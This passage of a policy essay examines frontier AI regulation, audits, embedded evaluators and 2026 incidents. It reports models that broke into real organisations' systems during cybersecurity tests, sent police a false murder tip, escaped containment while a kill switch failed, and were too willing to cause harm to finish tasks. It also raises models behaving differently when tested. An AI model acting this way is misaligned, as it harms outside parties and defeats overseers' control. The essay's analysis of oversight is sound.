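California adopted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish a report with each new model. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

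Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) calls the California and New York laws a "disclosure-driven framework", but California's SB 53 also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. This process duty is probably the most important part of the law. It targets what Bromley and Powell called policy–practice decoupling, in which an organisation has a rule and ignores it. It does little about means–ends decoupling, in which an organisation follows a rule that doesn't achieve its purpose, because a developer can comply fully by promising weak precautions and carrying them out. The law may also discourage detailed promises, since a vague framework is harder to break.

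New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to align it with California's law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The amendment cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, AI Law Wiki reports.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the act follows the same basic template as the other two states' laws but has stronger rules on internal whistleblowing and requires a third-party audit. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, says no other state AI law requires developers to hire independent auditors to assess their compliance. The audits start in 2028, which allows time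 to build the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

A compliance audit can show whether a developer kept its promises, but not whether those promises were strict enough. The developer also hires the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the reforms.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a committee of independent directors oversees everyone involved. The accord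 creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

In December, the accord's signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to its first deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene its board committee.

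Auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with one. The auditor may also start a month before the company has minimum standards to audit against. These standards are internal, so two companies could pass audits against different standards.

Under the accord, companies should ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This is close to a duty to achieve an outcome, and anyone could in principle count the failures, but the accord sets no penalty for them.

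The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, linked to an executive order of 2 June. On 9 September, a group of advocates was still asking the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until the framework is public, outsiders can't judge whether developers comply with it.

### From a risk threshold to a release

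A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of danger. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies that had published one.

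For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a framework it has since rewritten. That framework required stricter safeguards before release for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction.

In one test, Anthropic gave people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the safety report published with the model, those with only the internet scored about 25% on average, and those who also had a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored about 63%. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for stricter safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. It added classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous exchanges about biology as they happen, and made the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained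 model, harder to steal. The chief executive and a designated safety officer then had to approve the release.

An auditor could check each step in different ways:

| Step | Possible check | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Is the wording precise enough for two assessors to agree on whether a model has reached it? | Paper |
| Test | Did the testers have a version without safeguards, and enough time to use it? | Practice |
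| Test | Does a repeat of the test give a similar result? | Model |
| Safeguards | Do the classifiers cover every service that offers the model? | Practice |
| Safeguards | How often can skilled attackers get past them? | Model and its safeguards |
| Release | Did the responsible people sign the decision before release? | Paper |
| Release | Has a bad test result ever delayed a release? | Practice |

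Checks on the model are the hardest for a developer to satisfy with paperwork, but passing them doesn't rule out successful attacks. If testers make 1,000 attempts to get past the classifiers and all fail, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.3% by the rule of three. That still allows up to 3,000 successes in a million attempts, and real attackers may use methods the testers didn't try.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) similarly divides audits into three levels. The model level includes tests for dangerous capabilities, the system level includes access controls and monitoring, and the governance level includes board oversight and the rules for approving a release. At the governance level, auditors will depend most on documents and interviews.

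Even with good access, assessors may disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic also has an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR (2026) had originally found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this kind of risk was very low, though this didn't mean the risk was high. An auditor who checked only that Anthropic had written a risk report would have missed both the disagreement about the threshold and the inadequate support for the February conclusion.

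### Assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can cause harm while the company is still using it internally. It also argues that testing only the model is too narrow, because the risk depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use.

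In October 2026 Anthropic let six METR employees work in its offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into them.

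In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes narrower arrangements, in which each assessor works within a scope agreed with the company.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Access similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Agreed between OpenAI and each assessor |
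| Redactions | Anthropic, within preset categories | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Control over publication | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can ask for a delay |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. The team will examine training, testing and internal use, so it will look at OpenAI's practices as well as its models. It will also check whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about such an attempt.

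Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). The pilot evaluates the tests rather than the behaviour of the models themselves.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI's pilot program appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge, but he welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the pilot plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord. If he is right about the accord, it requires considerably less than Altman promised.

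Giving reviewers more access doesn't necessarily let the public see more evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report. The evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had much deeper access, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

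METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Apollo Research also secured the right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. These rights help readers judge how much weight to give a conclusion, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis without access to the evidence.

These arrangements also need independent funding to last. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

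Without standard labels, buyers may not notice how much these assessments differ, and might mistake a six-week review of some tests for a full examination of the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes standard "AI Assurance Levels" to make clear what buyers can and can't conclude from each audit. It also proposes that auditors assess the whole organisation, including security and safety decisions, and not just one model.

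### Safety cases

A developer can also use a safety case to justify using or releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Unlike a checklist, it requires the developer to explain why its precautions are enough. For example, a developer might argue that staff could stop a dangerous model in time because they can halt it within 30 seconds of an order. An assessor could test the 30-second claim by ordering a halt without warning and timing it. But the argument also assumes that someone will notice the danger and that the model can't do serious damage before it stops. A checklist might include the halt time but leave out those assumptions.

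Writing a safety case is still a process requirement. The developer chooses the argument and evidence, and can overlook a danger, as a meat plant can in its hazard analysis.

### Duties that depend on results

Incident reporting comes closest to the outcome data that regulators collect in other industries. In California, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will give them 72 hours after they learn of an incident, according to CIO Dive. The EU's Code sets a limit of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm.

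California's definition also covers some near misses. One is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Such reports could reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. But the developer usually has to discover the incident on its own, so, as with recalls, a careful company may report more than a careless one.

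These laws require developers to report harm, but their fines are mainly for breaking process and disclosure duties. In California, a developer can be fined for ignoring its framework even if nobody is hurt, but may not be fined if it follows a weak framework and contributes to a disaster. The maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover would be $600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

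Liability depends more directly on harm. People injured by an AI system may be able to sue under ordinary law, although they may struggle to prove what caused the injury. A revised EU directive, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Software makers can then owe compensation for injuries caused by a defect, even if they weren't careless.

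Tests of model behaviour are outcome measures, but they measure the product rather than harm in the world, much as a laboratory test can find *Salmonella* in chicken without showing that anyone fell ill. The people who scored 63% with Claude Opus 4 wrote plans in a trial, and nobody built a weapon. A real attack would also depend on who uses the model, what safeguards they face and whether they can carry out the plan. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently in ordinary use, as Volkswagen's cars did on the road.

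## Does compliance tell us anything about AI developers' safety?

Two groups have scored AI developers on their safety practices, but neither set out to test whether high scorers later have fewer incidents. Perhaps no one has tested this yet.

### What the scores measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises, such as testing models for dangers and protecting model weights from theft. The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%.

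These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company got zero on an indicator if the researchers found no document showing that it had kept the promise, even though only one of the eight promises was about reporting to the public. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. Some of them may have had good security but not disclosed it, while others build few models and had little to protect.

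The *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgement. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, based on public documents and a survey of the companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

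The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Over the next few months, the four highest-ranked companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) all disclosed incidents in which their models had got into outside computer systems. These incidents are weak evidence that a good grade predicts worse safety, because the same companies build some of the most capable models, which are better at getting into such systems. Ten of the 37 indicators also concern sharing information, so a company that is open about its problems will tend to have both a better grade and more known incidents.

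Nine companies are also too few for a statistical test. If the true correlation between grades and incidents were 0.25, as it was between audit scores and safety in the earlier example, researchers would need about 120 companies for an 80% chance of detecting it. With nine companies, the true correlation would have to be about 0.8 to give them the same chance.

### Fifteen developer-years

There is even less data on catastrophes. Suppose five developers have each built frontier models for three years without causing a catastrophe. With 15 developer-years of data, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the risk of about 3/15, or 20% per developer per year. The exact formula gives 18%.

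If the risk really were 18%, the chance that at least one of the five would cause a catastrophe in the next year would be:

1 − 0.82^5 ≈ 0.63

The clean record doesn't show that the risk is far lower, though there may be good reasons to think it is. Five developers would need to go 60 years without a catastrophe to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

An AI developer's past safety record is also a weaker guide to its future safety than a refinery's is, because the product keeps changing. Anthropic first ran cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, with a set of 40 challenges. By the summer of 2026, its models had broken into real companies' systems during such tests, so a clean record from 2024 would be little evidence that these newer models are safe.

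### Anthropic's evaluations

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's search of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day, and by the second it had found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April.

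The models were doing hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected. Neither company had checked the set-up carefully enough to notice. An auditor would have found the fault at once by trying to open a web page from the test machine, but not by reading the instructions.

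Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally it only used software to review a sample of the records afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare, since only six of the 141,006 runs were involved in the three incidents. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about a 50% chance.

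Anthropic's automated monitors flagged training environments that might teach a model to cheat, but staff who reviewed the flags wrongly dismissed some as false alarms.

The first search had also missed some records. Anthropic reported in September that staff had found them in August, while gathering files for METR to review, and that they contained a fourth incident, from January. So preparing for an outside review exposed a failure that the company's own search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

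Anthropic also changed its explanation of what caused the incidents. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that their targets were real and were too willing to cause harm to finish a task. Its pre-release audits had not indicated behaviour this severe.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company said these cases had "minimal real-world impact". In one, a model was making up practice tasks and performing them on random web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

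According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions in that case banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Because the instructions had this gap, like the incomplete hazard analyses at meat plants, a check on whether the model had obeyed them might have found no violation.

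Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police website had marked it as spam, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

In nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a Claude model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This happened even though the test was set up as intended. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, a normal practice at the time that it has since changed.

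### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI tightened its procedures after the Hugging Face incident and had another failure a month later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

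OpenAI also began to require monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in this kind of training or in evaluations. If the monitoring system raises its most serious alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access during a training run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model reached a public chatbot service, and that OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch also failed.

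The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the safeguards now in place. It makes two claims that an inspector could test directly: frontier models are trained without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI had only started to put some of its August requirements in place, so September's failure doesn't show that they were the wrong ones. But a grade based on the company's written procedures would probably have been higher in early September, shortly before its containment failed again, than in June. The speed of the response is more encouraging, because OpenAI stopped work on the day of the incident, whereas some of Anthropic's incidents had gone unnoticed for months.

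Companies' written promises to pause were a poor predictor of whether they paused. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their training anyway.

### Why a firm that looks harder reports more

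On 22 July, Anthropic knew of no incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Two days later it knew of three, and in August it found a fourth. The count rose only because the company searched for incidents that had already happened, so a developer that never searched would still have reported zero.

The victims might not have corrected that figure. Anthropic reached two of the first three organisations before it published its report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. According to Bot Mutiny, Google's Gemini model entered three companies' websites during a test in May, and Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Meta's incident involved an error by an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US Representative Lieu's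 website.

Regulators could make incident counts more comparable by measuring how well each developer searches. Suppose an outside body secretly adds 50 invented incidents to each of two developers' records. Reviewers at the first developer find 40 of them, along with four real incidents. Reviewers at the second find ten, along with one real incident.

| | Invented incidents found | Share found | Real incidents found | Estimated real total |
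|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 40 of 50 | 80% | 4 | 5 |
| Second developer | 10 of 50 | 20% | 1 | 5 |

The first developer reports four times as many incidents as the second, but the best estimate is that each had five. The estimate is rough because there are so few real incidents, and it works only if the invented incidents are about as hard to find as real ones.

This is also a reason for caution about the monitors that Anthropic built after its incidents. When the company tested them, they blocked every case in its October report, but their designers already knew about those cases. A better test would use incidents the designers had never seen. Anthropic also found that another set of monitors, which review records after a run, would have missed the most serious of the cybersecurity incidents.

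### Four proposals for oversight

Coglianese and Crum (2025) favour management-based regulation of AI. They think AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for fixed "guardrails", and would rather keep firms on a flexible "leash".

The 2026 incidents partly support them. A rule written in 2024 might well not have told developers to check an outside tester's network settings, but the developers' own procedures missed this too. In California, a required safety programme seemed to help mainly where inspectors did more than read the document, and a similar rule for AI would probably need inspectors who can do the same.

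OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* takes this approach further by proposing that developers be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though the company admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed in 2025 that governments authorise private bodies to oversee AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that met a body's standards would get some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. These bodies might attract better technical staff than a government agency and update their standards faster.

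The experiment in Gujarat suggests that if developers can choose and pay their overseer, they may choose a lenient one. The government could withdraw a lax body's authorisation, but it would first have to find out which bodies were lax, for example by repeating some of their checks. The protection from lawsuits makes finding them more important, because victims may lose the chance to win compensation if an overseer wrongly approves a careless developer.

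Others would require developers to show that a frontier model is safe and get government approval before releasing it, as the FDA requires for new drugs. Critics point out that a drug is a fixed product with a stated use, whereas a general-purpose model has many uses and its developer keeps updating it. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, who examined the idea in 2024, also thought it was a poor fit where nobody can yet say what the harms would be.

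Approval at release would also have come too late to prevent many of the 2026 incidents, which happened while companies were training or testing models. A regulator would need powers over training and testing too. If the FDA's experience with software precertification is a guide, a developer's good record could not replace tests of each model.

Supporters of liability would let developers choose their own methods and make them pay for the harm they cause. No company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages in cases of smaller harm where the developer's conduct also risked an uninsurable disaster. Developers would then have a financial reason to prevent near misses.

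But the organisations that hadn't noticed the intrusions could hardly have sued over them. If victims learn of an incident only when the developer tells them, heavy damages also give the developer a reason not to look for incidents. A court or regulator could reduce this problem by imposing smaller penalties for incidents that a developer reports promptly and larger ones for those it hides, as long as someone else has a reasonable chance of finding the hidden ones.

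### How AI compares with the industries studied

| Condition | Industries studied | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated production | Factories make the same product many times | Each new model is different, but developers run each one many times |
| Known link from control to hazard | Often strong, as with heat and bacteria | Strong for isolating a test from the internet, weak for training a model to behave well |
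| Many comparable firms | 2,244 plants in the device study | Nine companies in the AI Safety Index |
| Visible outcomes | Injuries, recalls and failed samples, though many go unreported | Detailed records inside the company, little visible from outside |
| Independent inspectors | Government inspectors, often with legal powers | A few invited evaluators, and new EU powers |

Compliance is hard to use as a predictor of safety in frontier AI mainly because there are few firms and the link between controls and hazards is weakly established. Anthropic found no single root cause for the faulty reasoning in its most serious incident. In a simulated version of that incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic has only a hypothesis about why the newer models did better, and it is unsure how far these results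 apply outside the simulation.

The link between compliance and safety is much clearer for some controls. Anthropic believes that none of its four cybersecurity incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. An unchecked test environment is therefore a more useful warning sign than a low overall score, just as warm chicken in a Seattle restaurant was a better warning than a low hygiene score.

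Unlike most of the industries studied, AI developers that keep records can also search months of their models' actions for a problem nobody had thought of at the time. A meat plant, for example, can't go back and inspect every patty it made in January. Regulators could use evidence from these searches if they had access to the records or could at least check how the developer had searched them.

The lessons about how to run an audit should apply best to AI developers. An auditor who fears losing a client has a reason to be lenient whether the client makes textiles or AI models, and one who reads only documents can miss a broken control at either kind of company. The case for paying auditors independently, making surprise checks and repeating some of the auditors' measurements is therefore fairly strong, although the best evidence comes from one experiment on pollution.

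The finding that badly graded device plants have more failures applies less well to AI developers. We can reasonably expect a developer with serious lapses in monitoring to have more incidents than a similar one without them, but the size of the gap could be very different from the one for device plants. None of the evidence shows that a developer with a good safety framework is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

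A regulator could randomise inspections within a company, since nine companies are too few to repeat California's trial of random inspections. If a developer had 1,000 test environments, an outside body could choose 500 at random for surprise checks, then examine all 1,000 six months later. If 4% of the checked environments and 8% of the others had faults such as an open internet connection, that would be good evidence that the checks worked, because a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Staff who knew about the trial might start checking the other 500 as well, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.
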